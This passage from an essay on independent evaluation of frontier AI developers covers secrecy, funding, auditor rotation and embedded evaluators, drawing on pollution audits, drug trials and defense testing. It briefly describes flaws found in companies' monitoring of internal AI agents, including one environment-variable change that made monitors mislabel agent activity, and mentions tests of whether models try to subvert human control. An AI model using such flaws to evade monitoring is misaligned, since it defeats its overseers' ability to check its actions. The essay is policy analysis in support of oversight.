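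Without METR's review, a later evaluator might also have misdated the change. The private figures suggest that Anthropic was already near a factor of two in the summer, but an evaluator comparing "not yet by a factor of 2" in August with "around twice the rate" in November might conclude that the change happened between those months.

METR has reviewed earlier reports by Anthropic on different terms. In 2025 METR read both the full and the redacted drafts of a report on the risk of sabotage, and commented on the redactions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers Anthropic's risk report of February 2026. METR had no specific redactions to comment on in that review, but Anthropic had relied substantially on evidence that it only summarized, including internal tests, signs of acceleration and a staff survey. METR did not review whether leaving out the underlying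 evidence was appropriate.

Readers can see where a report has been redacted, but not what a summary leaves out. A developer can therefore publish a report with no redactions that still omits most of what a later evaluator would need. If reviewers check only the redactions, the developer has an incentive to summarize instead. Asking reviewers to compare the public version with the private one, as METR did in November, avoids this.

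### What secrecy protects

Evaluators face attackers. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key it used to access public models and spent a substantial amount of its credit. In May, attackers probed its public-facing systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point METR had mistakenly left exposed. The attempt failed, and METR believes that neither incident exposed sensitive information. It treated both as near misses and spent more on security. A developer deciding whether to send an evaluator its training records would reasonably consider these incidents.

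With deeper access, an attacker or a dishonest evaluator could take more. Charnock and colleagues point out that researchers can sometimes work out details of a model's design from the probabilities it gives to tokens. A version of the model that doesn't refuse requests could help a malicious evaluator carry out a cyberattack. Records of how testers got past a model's safeguards could help others do the same.

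Some findings are dangerous to publish for similar reasons. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported vulnerabilities in OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents, as it stood on and before July 21. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its working systems, though Bot Mutiny notes that METR has not verified this. Withholding technical details until a fix is in place protects the public, as long as someone independent can later check the fix.

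Charnock and colleagues also warn that an evaluator working for several companies could inadvertently carry tacit knowledge from one to another. This risk is hard to separate from the main advantage of such an evaluator, whose staff recognize problems sooner because they have seen many companies' models. A contract can forbid staff from sharing a developer's training methods and allow them to share a lesson about faulty tests, but they remember both and may not know which one an idea came from.

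These are good reasons to keep some information from the public, and sometimes to limit who within an evaluator can see it, but they are weaker reasons to keep it from a later evaluator that accepts the same duties as the first. The later evaluator needs the old evidence to judge the new model, and sharing it adds one confidential recipient without making the evidence public. Trade secrets in AI also lose value as methods change, while old test records can become more useful for comparing several generations of models.

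### Ways to give secure access

Developers can give evaluators deeper access without handing over the model. In what researchers call structured access, evaluators use tools that run on the developer's computers. They might fine-tune a model or examine its internal workings while its weights, the numbers that training produces, stay on the developer's servers. The developer can also limit which tools are available and record how evaluators use them.

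Charnock and colleagues suggest protecting documents with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts that shut off automatically, encrypted file transfer, and rooms where evaluators read sensitive papers on site. Developers can limit each person's access to what the job requires and screen people before they start. They could also reserve the most hazardous material, such as details of biological tests, for evaluators with strong security.

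Charnock and colleagues think that such safeguards can probably manage the risks, and that the benefits of wider access might outweigh its drawbacks. They point out that companies already undertake many outside assessments that no law requires. But this shows only that companies find the access they now give worthwhile. A month of white-box access would take more staff time and carry more risk than a short black-box test, so a company could sensibly refuse it and still accept the test.

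Two more technical methods, secure enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs, are further from routine use. Both need to become more efficient before developers can rely on them for large models. A secure enclave is a protected computing environment where an evaluator could run tests without either side seeing all of the other's material. METR could keep its tasks private while OpenAI or Anthropic kept its model private. Current enclaves require all parties to be online at the same time. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a calculation is correct without revealing the data behind it.

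If Anthropic used such a proof for METR's figure of 1.97, it could convince outsiders that the figure followed from the private data by a stated formula, but not that the data were complete or that this indicator was the right one to use. A proof of this kind also cannot check how METR weighed conflicting evidence, which made up much of its November assessment.

Most of these methods are designed to let an evaluator learn something once and to limit what it keeps. An expiring account protects the developer's secrets, but the evaluator's notes may be lost when the account closes. Restricting each person to part of the evidence reduces the damage from a leak, but it also means nobody remembers the whole case. A secure-access agreement should therefore specify what happens to the notes, the unredacted report and the data when the evaluator leaves.

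The developer could keep a sealed copy and let a later evaluator read it on site under the same confidentiality terms. Since the developer could alter the file, the first evaluator, here METR, should also publish a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents and a secret random number. Changing even one character would produce a different fingerprint. An evaluator who opened the file two years later could recalculate the hash and confirm that it was the version METR had sealed, without METR publishing any of it.

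The developer could still delete the file or refuse to open it, so keeping a copy with a government institute would be safer, although the file could then leak from there too. The parties could also agree on a date for reviewing each redaction. By then some of the secrets would probably be obsolete, and the people who understood the evidence might still be available to explain it.

Evaluators who have access to old evidence may still not be able to use it well. EconoTimes cites Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, as stressing that evaluators also need expertise and repeatable tests. A newcomer who opens METR's sealed file in 2028 will find measures that Anthropic may have stopped using and estimates that its staff disagreed about. An hour's conversation with one of the people who conducted the fifteen interviews could help more than additional data, if the confidentiality agreement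 allows it.

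## Who pays the evaluator, and what payment does to the findings

Developers control what evaluators see and can cut parts of what they publish, and some developers also pay them. An evaluator that wants more work from a client has a reason to please it, but this alone doesn't show that its findings are wrong. Testing whether payment affects findings would take an experiment that changes how some evaluators are paid, leaves the rest alone, and checks both groups' reports against the facts. Economists have run such an experiment with pollution auditors in India.

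### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the state of Gujarat, factories that could pollute heavily must submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory traditionally chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the state's pollution regulator over two years. They left 240 plants under the old system and randomly chose another 233 for a reform with four parts:

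- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the checkers' readings.

Under the old system, plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors presumably skipped measurements and made up the numbers. The reform set a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. In the second year, the least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees and the most accurate half got 52,500.

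Late in the second year, the checkers also visited plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. This let the researchers compare false reporting in the two groups.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Dust readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings just under the limit, according to checkers | 19% | 14% |

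"Just under" means between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, where a reading shows compliance without looking suspiciously good. The reform greatly reduced false reporting but did not end it. Audit firms that worked for plants in both groups reported more truthfully at the plants under the reform, so the reform did not succeed merely by attracting more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants. A few extremely dirty plants in the other group account for part of this gap, and limiting the influence of the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The dirtiest plants seem to have cut their emissions most, while the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator saving its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. The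 regulator did impose such penalties, cutting off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten in the year before the study.

The experiment tested all four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped at the start of the second year, just as pay for accuracy began, which suggests that this pay had some effect of its own. The changes also depend on one another. A plant that can choose its auditor will look for a lenient one even if somebody else pays, and an assigned auditor can still take a bribe if nobody checks the work.

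### Which parts AI evaluation could copy

Gujarat's auditors invented data on a large scale, and there is no sign that frontier AI evaluators do anything similar. An AI evaluator is more likely to leave out an awkward question or give the developer the benefit of the doubt, though the same incentives could produce both kinds of failure.

A central fund would be fairly easy to copy, although someone would have to decide how much each developer pays into it. Assigning evaluators at random would be harder, because only a handful of organizations test frontier models, and they specialize. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the study, all qualified to do the same work, but an expert in biological risk can't replace a team that tests models' hacking abilities. An outside body could instead choose from a short list of qualified evaluators, which would still stop the developer from choosing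 a lenient one.

Random checks look most promising. A second evaluator could repeat a fifth of the tasks on the same checkpoint, or reread a fifth of the transcripts without knowing how the first evaluator had scored them. If the first evaluator had wrongly excused ten cases of cheating, the second would have about an 89 percent chance of seeing at least one. The checks would have to happen while the checkpoint is still available. They would also give a second organization some experience of the tasks and the model, which would help if the first one closed or lost its contract.

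Paying evaluators for accuracy, as Gujarat did with its pollution auditors, would work badly for AI safety evaluations. Gujarat's checkers measured the same pollutants as the auditors, at the same places and with the same equipment, so a large gap usually meant that the auditor was wrong. But two competent AI evaluators can disagree about whether a model was cheating. If their pay depended on agreement, each would have a reason to give the conventional answer, and an evaluator that reported something new would lose money for it.

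Even if AI developers copied Gujarat's approach to auditing, they would still lack its regulator. More truthful audits reduced pollution there because factories expected the regulator to punish them. A more truthful report on an AI model has less effect if the developer can release the model anyway.

### Sponsored drug trials

Drug companies pay for many of the trials of their own products, and researchers have compared these with other trials for decades. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for the medical research network Cochrane, combined 75 papers on drug and device studies. Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to report favorable results on whether the product worked (95 percent confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach favorable overall conclusions (1.19 to 1.51). If half of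 the other studies reached favorable conclusions, about two-thirds of the sponsored ones would.

The sponsored studies did no worse on standard checks of method, and they did better on blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. But their conclusions matched their own results less often. Lundh and colleagues therefore suspect biases that the standard checks miss. A company can compare its drug with a weak competitor, give the competitor at a poor dose, or choose to publish the outcomes that favor its drug. Sponsors may also pick drugs that are more likely to work. Because the review was not an experiment like the one in Gujarat, it can't separate that explanation from bias.

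In AI, a developer could similarly get reassuring results from honest evaluators by choosing what they examine. It could ask for tests of familiar risks and decline a request for data about a new one. Each report might be accurate, but none would cover the new risk. Someone who kept a list of every question an evaluator had proposed, with the reason for dropping any of them, would be more likely to notice the omission. The list would be most useful to a new evaluator, who would otherwise see only the questions that earlier evaluations covered.

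### When one contractor fails

A contractor's mistakes can affect many clients. Cetero Research, an American contract research organization, measured drug levels in blood samples for companies that wanted to show that their products, mostly generics, behaved like existing drugs. In 2011 the FDA announced that the data Cetero's Houston laboratory produced from April 2005 to June 2010 were unreliable. Cetero's own investigation had found at least 1,900 cases in which the records named technicians who were not at the laboratory at the time. The FDA told drug companies that they might have to repeat or confirm the studies. Garver and Seife (2013) reported in ProPublica's *FDA Let Drugs Approved on Fraudulent Research Stay on the Market* that the FDA had approved about 100 drugs based at least partly on Cetero's tests.

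The European Medicines Agency faced a larger case after Spanish inspectors found irregularities in data from Synapse Labs, a contractor in Pune, India. Its review covered more than 400 medicines, approved or awaiting approval, that relied on Synapse's studies. In December 2023 the agency recommended suspending most of them and found enough evidence from other sources for only about 35. It had no evidence that the medicines were harmful or ineffective, but nobody could rely on the studies meant to show that they worked like the originals.

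These cases are about record-keeping and supervision as much as payment, but payment probably made them worse. A company that sells generic drugs wants a finished study and has little reason to pay extra for someone to look for faults in it. The companies sold different drugs but all depended on the same laboratory's honesty.

AI evaluation is even more concentrated. The mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 affected its time horizons for models from many companies, and several of Irregular's customers had used the evaluation scenario that left an internet connection open. Neither case involved fraud. METR could recalculate its figures because it had kept the scores, while drug companies with tainted studies often had to run new studies. An evaluator with many clients should keep better records than one with a single client, since more people will need them if something turns out to be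 wrong.

### Who may test an American weapon

Congress has dealt with conflicts of interest in defense testing by barring employees of the contractor that built a major weapon system from taking part in its operational test (10 U.S.C. 4171). They may operate, maintain or support the system in the test only if the Pentagon plans for them to do the same work in combat, since the test would otherwise be unrealistic.

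The statute also bars the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation from hiring outside advisers on the testing of a system if they helped develop, produce or test it for the military or another defense contractor. The director can waive this rule by explaining in writing how the adviser will remain impartial, and the Pentagon's inspector general reviews the waivers. Contractors with such a history also may not help set the criteria for collecting data or judging performance, unless their only involvement was testing for the federal government.

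The last exception preserves useful knowledge by letting a company that tested an earlier version of a missile for the government help plan the next test. The rule excludes only those whose experience with a system gives them a stake in its success, such as the company that designed the missile.

AI has no such rule, and a strict version would be awkward. METR prototyped an early approach for developers to match their safeguards to what their models can do, and many developers adopted policies based on it. METR now assesses companies that follow those policies. This conflict of interest is much weaker than having designed the product under test, but an evaluator may be slow to notice faults in an approach it invented. It also understands the approach better than a newcomer. A written waiver with outside review, as in defense, would let such an evaluator do the work while leaving a record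 of why someone thought the arrangement was fair.

### Anthropic and Accenture

Anthropic has chosen to pay at least one of its evaluators directly. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes a partnership led by Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, whose staff will attack models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of work, an average of at least $200 million a year each. METR said in late 2025 that its three main lines of work could each make good use of about $5 million in 2026. The sums measure different things, but they give an idea of how much larger a paid industry could become than one that relies on donations.

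Money on this scale could help preserve institutional memory. Five years is long enough to train people and keep them from one model to the next. A firm of Accenture's size can also afford secure archives and people to maintain them, though it would have to choose to spend the money that way.

Accenture had revenue of nearly $70 billion in its 2025 fiscal year, so even $200 million a year from Anthropic would be only about 0.3 percent of it. Losing the contract would hurt Accenture far less than losing a major client would hurt a small evaluator, though Faculty's own managers might feel differently. But Accenture's other ties to Anthropic may matter more than the fee. Stanciuc points out that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture also helps other businesses adopt AI. A report that described Claude as dangerous could hurt some of that business,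 but Accenture also has good reason to find out whether a product it relies on so heavily is safe.

Anthropic doesn't present the arrangement as ideal. It says no settled system exists for funding independent evaluation, and Stanciuc reports Anthropic's view that the money should come from pooled or government sources, which do not yet exist. A month later Anthropic said it wants evaluators that hold no equity in the company they evaluate and don't depend on it financially or operationally. Whether an evaluator that uses Claude Code so widely is operationally independent depends on how easily it could switch to another tool.

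Credit ratings offer some evidence on how payment affects findings. Companies that issue bonds usually pay for their own ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Strobl and Xia (2011), who compared ratings of the same companies by an agency that the companies paid and one that investors paid. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. If AI evaluation works similarly, an evaluator's hope of a larger contract next year is more of a concern than a one-off fee.

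### METR's money and METR's access

METR relies on donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. It lists a wide range of foundations and individuals as supporters, and has some public funding, including a contract to give technical help to the European AI Office. Its conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reducing conflicts where possible and, in its reports on companies, disclosing any that remain.

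Other evaluators have different rules about which money they accept. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that employees of Anthropic gave 32 percent of Transluce's revenue in 2025 and employees of OpenAI another 6 percent, all as unrestricted donations, which METR would have refused. Transluce received nothing from the companies themselves and, as of the policy's last update, had done no paid evaluations, though the policy allows them if Transluce discloses the payment. Apollo Research takes a more commercial approach. Under *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it generally asks for fair market pay, refuses any payment that depends on the outcome, and keeps staff with a financial interest out of the work.

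METR accepts free tokens from developers and uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that this undermines METR's refusal of cash, because tokens are the main product the companies sell and METR's are worth millions of dollars. The tokens used for evaluations alone may be worth much less. A run of METR's suite takes about 1,000 attempts. If each used 5 million tokens at an assumed price of $5 per million, the run would cost $25,000. But METR would otherwise have to buy the tokens it uses for everyday engineering, so losing them would hurt even if it could pay for the evaluations.

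Gyges makes several other arguments against relying on METR:

- METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it worked out of a research center that also hosted some of those employees. Accounting rules would often disqualify an auditor with comparable ties.
- Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work whose main donors have invested in Anthropic, supported the organization from which METR grew. It also funded a program at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that later gave METR $10 million. Coefficient's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to its president.
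- METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands.
- Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes.

The last point, the size of METR's staff, seems the most serious because it limits how much METR can examine, whatever anyone's motives, though it is little evidence of whether METR is honest. The funding argument is weaker, because Gyges admits having no proof that Coefficient meant the RAND money for METR, and METR itself took no money from Anthropic. The social ties are harder to assess. They could make METR's staff reluctant to embarrass friends, but may also help them hear about problems that a stranger would miss.

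Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports similar attacks on several outside evaluators over their ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of the work on AI safety. In an older statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight, and it described its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots. Some of the disagreement is therefore about the role that others, including Anthropic, have since asked METR to play.

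METR has also described how its need for access affected its work. In its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote that it relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this influenced several choices:

| Choice | What a later evaluator may lose |
|---|---|
| Any company could leave the pilot without METR disclosing it | The fact that the company took part, and any findings up to that point |
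| METR had a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions | Details that supported the main claims |
| METR left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant | Early signs of a problem that might look more important later |
| METR tried not to invite comparisons between companies | Some of the benefit of one evaluator having seen all four |

METR stands by its conclusions, and the companies had no right to approve the report as a whole. It is also good practice for evaluators to leave out claims they can't defend. But a weak sign of trouble may mean more when it appears at two companies in a row, and a successor can't make that connection if nobody recorded the signs. METR could keep its unpublished observations in a confidential file.

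Companies could leave METR's pilot silently, much as companies running medical trials used to say nothing about those that went badly. In response, leading medical journals began in 2005 to require researchers to register a trial before enrolling patients if they wanted to publish it. A public register could likewise record that an AI evaluation had begun, without naming an unreleased model. But this might make companies less willing to join a pilot like METR's, which is presumably why METR let them leave silently.

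METR is independent of company money, but it needed data from Anthropic. In November 2026 it still published criticism of the wording of an Anthropic risk report. This counts against the view that depending on a company for access makes criticism impossible, though one case cannot show what METR left unsaid.

### Job offers and former employers

Money can also reach individual evaluators through their careers. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organizations, has a standard called AEF-1 for independent evaluations. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that the AEF-1 checklist has a question about whether evaluation staff currently work for the company or a direct competitor, but not about whether they used to or soon might. One member of the team behind METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company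 about a job. METR disclosed this and correctly answered "No" to the question about current employment.

Scientific journals usually ask about recent interests as well. *PNAS*, for example, asks about the 48 months before submission. Bak-Coleman applies the same idea to Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI for METR and then worked on the *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention his earlier job.

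Cunningham's experience at OpenAI also makes him more valuable to METR. Someone who has worked inside a developer knows how its staff talk about results and which internal data to ask for. If METR barred former employees from evaluating their old companies for four years, it would avoid some conflicts of interest, but much of what they knew would be out of date before they could use it. Disclosing their past employment instead would let METR use that knowledge while it is current. METR could also let a former employee explain how the company works while someone else decides what the evidence means, much as a weapon's contractor may maintain the weapon during a test but not judge its performance.

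An evaluator's talks with the company about a future job are harder to defend, because they add little knowledge and give the evaluator a direct reason to please the company. Moving the evaluator to another project would usually be simple, unless the team is so small that nobody else can do the work.

An investment from a lab's competitor can also give an evaluator a conflict of interest. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) notes that AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still has it, but would not rule out the assessment on that basis. Nothing public shows that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Bak-Coleman's broader complaint is that the same people and funders appear at many of the Forum's members. A second opinion from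 another member may therefore be less independent than it looks.

### The cost of changing evaluators

Changing evaluators regularly is a common remedy for familiarity, but the new evaluator has to learn what the old one knew. Research on financial audits shows the loss can be considerable. *Audit-Firm Tenure and the Quality of Financial Reports* (Johnson, Khurana and Reynolds, 2002) found lower-quality reports when an audit firm had been with a company for two or three years than when it had been there for four to eight, and no decline after nine years or more. *Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (Carcello and Nagy, 2004) found that fraud was more likely in an auditor's first three years with a client, but found no evidence that it was more likely after a long relationship.

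These comparisons may exaggerate the harm, since companies in trouble are more likely to change auditors. Italy is a better test because its law made companies change audit firms after a fixed period, whether or not they were in trouble. In *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (2015), Cameran, Francis and colleagues found that new auditors worked about 17 percent more hours than normal in the first year, and that the quality of reported earnings was lower in the first three years than later.

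Evidence from factory audits points the other way. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring global supply chains*, studied nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at suppliers. Auditors reported fewer violations when one of them had visited the same factory before, when the factory paid for the audit, and when the team had less experience or training. So a team may do best with plenty of auditing experience but little history with the particular factory. One explanation for the difference from financial auditing is that a factory inspector can see a blocked fire exit on the first visit, while understanding a large company's accounts takes years.

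The learning formula from factory research gives a rough idea of how much knowledge is lost by rotating evaluators. In the formula, λ is the share of experience kept each month. Suppose a new evaluator knows nothing specific about a developer and works with it steadily. After k months, it has 1 − λᵏ of the most such knowledge it could ever build up. The figures below average this share over the evaluator's whole term.

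| Length of term | Average share if 4% fades each month | Average share if 25% fades each month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 23% | 76% |
| 3 years | 49% | 92% |
| 10 years | 80% | 98% |

How much is lost by rotating evaluators depends on how long their knowledge stays useful. Tricks for spotting how the latest model cheats probably become obsolete quickly, so replacing an evaluator who knows them loses little. Knowledge of how a developer makes decisions, where it keeps its records and which of its past assurances proved wrong is likely to last longer, and frequent rotation would waste much of it. A developer could therefore change the evaluators who test individual models fairly often and keep those who assess the whole company for longer.

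Rotating auditors also does little if their incentives stay the same. Gujarat already barred audit firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, but false reports were still common because a new auditor had the same reason as the old one to please the plant.

American law requires the lead partner on a financial audit to step aside after five years but lets the firm stay. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported compulsory rotation of audit firms in 2002, but Congress did not adopt it. Under the current rule, the firm keeps its files and most of its team, and someone new takes responsibility for the conclusions. METR or Accenture could rotate the leader of each assessment in the same way, provided they had enough senior people.

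When a company changes audit firms, the new auditor should, under American standards, question the old one before accepting the work, including about the managers' honesty and any disagreements with them. The client has to give permission, and if it refuses, the new auditor should consider what the refusal implies. The old auditor ordinarily lets the new one see its working papers too. An AI developer could give the same permission in its first contract with an evaluator, before there are any awkward findings it might want to hide.

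### Pooled funds, outside assignment and public money

An evaluator can take industry money without its payment depending on the developer's approval. The Health Effects Institute, an American research organization founded in 1980, gets its core funding in equal parts from the Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle makers. In the late 1990s, industry groups disputed two large studies that linked air pollution to earlier deaths, and the original researchers could not publish their subjects' confidential health records. The institute arranged for another team to get access to the original data and reanalyze it, and in 2000 that team largely confirmed the findings. A new AI evaluator would need similar access to evidence that the public cannot see.

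The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a similar system for AI, in which a federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. The proposal overstates the problem when it claims that AI safety currently relies entirely on companies' own tests or on evaluators they select. METR has tested some models without their developers' involvement, and governments do some testing of their own. But those evaluators still need a developer's permission to see an unreleased model or the company's internal records.

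The opt-in fee is a weakness, because a developer that expects a strict auditor can stay out. Even in Gujarat, where the regulator could close a plant for failing to submit an audit, about 30 percent of the plants in the study submitted none in a given year, some because they had shut down or disputed that the rule applied to them. A clearinghouse could ask developers to commit for several years before they know which auditor they will get, so that others would at least notice if a developer left early.

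With full public funding, the developer no longer pays the evaluator, but governments can also change their minds about funding. In 2025, cuts to the Pentagon's operational test office eliminated most of its civilian positions and its contractor support within weeks. A government may also want a favorable result, for instance if it hopes to use the model or to help a domestic company.

| Arrangement | Who can end the work | What could happen to the knowledge |
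|---|---|---|
| Developer pays, as Anthropic pays Accenture | The developer | A long contract can build it up, and a canceled one can scatter it |
| Donors pay and developers give free access, as with METR | Donors, or a developer that withdraws access | It stays with the evaluator, which can use some of it at other companies |
| A shared fund pays and an outside body assigns the evaluator | The outside body, or developers that opt out | The outside body can keep an archive and organize handovers |
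| Government staff do the testing | Politicians and officials | It can outlast any contract, but budget cuts can destroy it quickly |

A shared fund with outside assignment comes closest to the arrangement that worked in Gujarat. But frequent random reassignment would be a mistake in AI, because each new evaluator would spend much of its term learning about the developer. A better version would assign an evaluator for perhaps three to five years, require either side to give the fund reasons for ending the assignment, and pay a second evaluator to check a random sample of the work.

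The fund would also need to pay for more than finished reports. If evaluators earn money only when they test a new model, they have to find other work between releases, and their staff may leave. A steady annual payment would keep experienced people available. The fund could also pay for work that no single developer has much reason to fund, such as retesting old models when a test suite changes, or having a departing evaluator and its replacement test the same model together for a few weeks.

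## Resident evaluators and compulsory audits

An evaluator that stays with a developer between model releases doesn't have to relearn the company's systems each time. In the fall of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let evaluators work inside their offices, in one case with no announced end date. Legislators have also begun to require regular audits by outsiders, whether or not the developer would have invited them.

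### How long an assessment lasts

In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. Changing one environment variable, a setting that programs read when they run, made the system mislabel an agent's activity, so the monitors were much less likely to check it. METR described the flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An evaluator returning a few months later could have started with that knowledge instead of spending much of a three-week visit acquiring it, as a newcomer might.

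*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock et al.) compares three ways to set the length of such work. A fixed assessment ends on an agreed date. A flexible one ends when the evaluators have met agreed criteria, such as answering each question with a certain level of confidence. A continuous one has no planned end.

| Term | Set-up work | Knowledge of the developer's systems | Checking of fixes |
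|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Repeated for each assessment | Limited by the end date, then goes out of date | Only fixes made before the end date |
| Flexible | Repeated for each assessment | Deeper, because evaluators can follow up surprises, but also goes out of date | Possible if the criteria include it |
| Continuous | Mostly done once | Builds up and stays current | Evaluators can follow each fix and retest it after later changes |

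The set-up work includes vetting people, issuing laptops, opening accounts and learning how the systems fit together. If this takes five working days, an evaluator that made four 15-day visits in a year would spend 20 of its 60 days on set-up, while a team that stayed would spend five of its first 60. The real saving is probably smaller, because a developer's systems keep changing and a permanent team has to keep learning them.

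Fixed terms are popular because both sides can plan around them, but it is hard to choose the right length before anyone understands the systems. METR and Redwood Research originally planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI agreed to two more visits, which brought the total to six days and let the investigators deal with limitations they had found in earlier versions of their report. A flexible term would have allowed for this from the start, though the two sides may disagree about when the work is finished.

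The length of an assessment matters most for checking fixes. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. This is reasonable, since attackers can exploit a flaw that is published before it is fixed. But if the assessment ends before the developer finishes the fix, the evaluator has to trust that it works. Even a fix that works may fail after the next software update, and someone who remembers the original flaw is most likely to notice.

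Charnock and colleagues think the pace of AI progress already justifies continuous assessment. Where evaluators lack the staff for it, they suggest periodic flexible reviews, with extra ones after serious incidents or large jumps in capability. These extra reviews depend on the developer noticing and reporting the event, whereas a resident evaluator has a better chance of learning about it without a report.

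Continuous work takes up scarce staff, however. The six people METR has at Anthropic are about a sixth of its staff. Evaluators who stay at one developer may also grow too close to the people there. Charnock et al. suggest that evaluator staff who do not work at the developer should periodically review the findings. These reviews would also give a second group at the evaluator some knowledge of the developer, if the confidentiality terms let them see enough.

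### The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in September 2026 to give embedded evaluators ongoing access, with desks, company laptops and permissions like those of the internal teams that assess risk. Anthropic announced on October 15 that METR had started, and said it was in early talks with several other organizations, including Hugging Face.

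The new terms quickly made a difference. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on October 20, was written under an older agreement. It relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, though it removed nothing. On November 5 METR published two reports based on its new access. One assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and the other reviewed what Anthropic had told the public about that speedup. METR used the same documents for both, a saving of effort that a longer stay allows.

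OpenAI made four narrower agreements in November.

| Evaluator | Length or scope | Subject | What it will produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | No announced end | Risks across the company | Public risk assessments |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Two public reports |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | A public report, with a fuller assessment intended for early 2027 |
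| METR at OpenAI | First phase covers OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Misaligned behavior that OpenAI's tests may have missed | A further test of OpenAI's monitoring is also planned |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Embedded researchers who study models' internal workings | Monitoring and debugging of training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, some of them public |

In reinforcement learning, the model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results. Testing a model during this stage can reveal bad habits that are hard to see in the finished version.

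Only part of what each evaluator keeps will be public. Apollo's two reports will list the questions it could not assess, which would give a successor a place to start. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Some of what Apollo's six people learn may therefore remain only in their memories.

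Transluce will publish a list of the access it requested and whether OpenAI agreed. It can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, but its full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. At least one complete copy will exist outside the team Transluce is assessing, though a later evaluator would need permission to read it. Transluce's announcement does not explain what will happen to its working notes, and its staff will use devices OpenAI provides. METR's six employees at Anthropic also use Anthropic's equipment, according to EconoTimes. If Anthropic ended that arrangement, it would presumably get the equipment back, along with anything stored on it that METR had no right to copy.

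Much of the value of Goodfire's work will stay with OpenAI, whose researchers are its main audience. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares this work to ordinary contract work and relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly refused. A purchase would have kept the knowledge in one place, but it would also have made an outside assessor part of the company.

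An evaluator can carry confidential knowledge from one assignment to the next if the developer agrees. When METR (2026) reviewed the research section of Anthropic's February risk report, it used non-public information from its earlier review of Anthropic and new material. It concluded that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's claim that the risk was very low. Apollo had also worked with OpenAI before its pilot there, testing training methods meant to stop models from scheming.

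### Sam Altman's pledge

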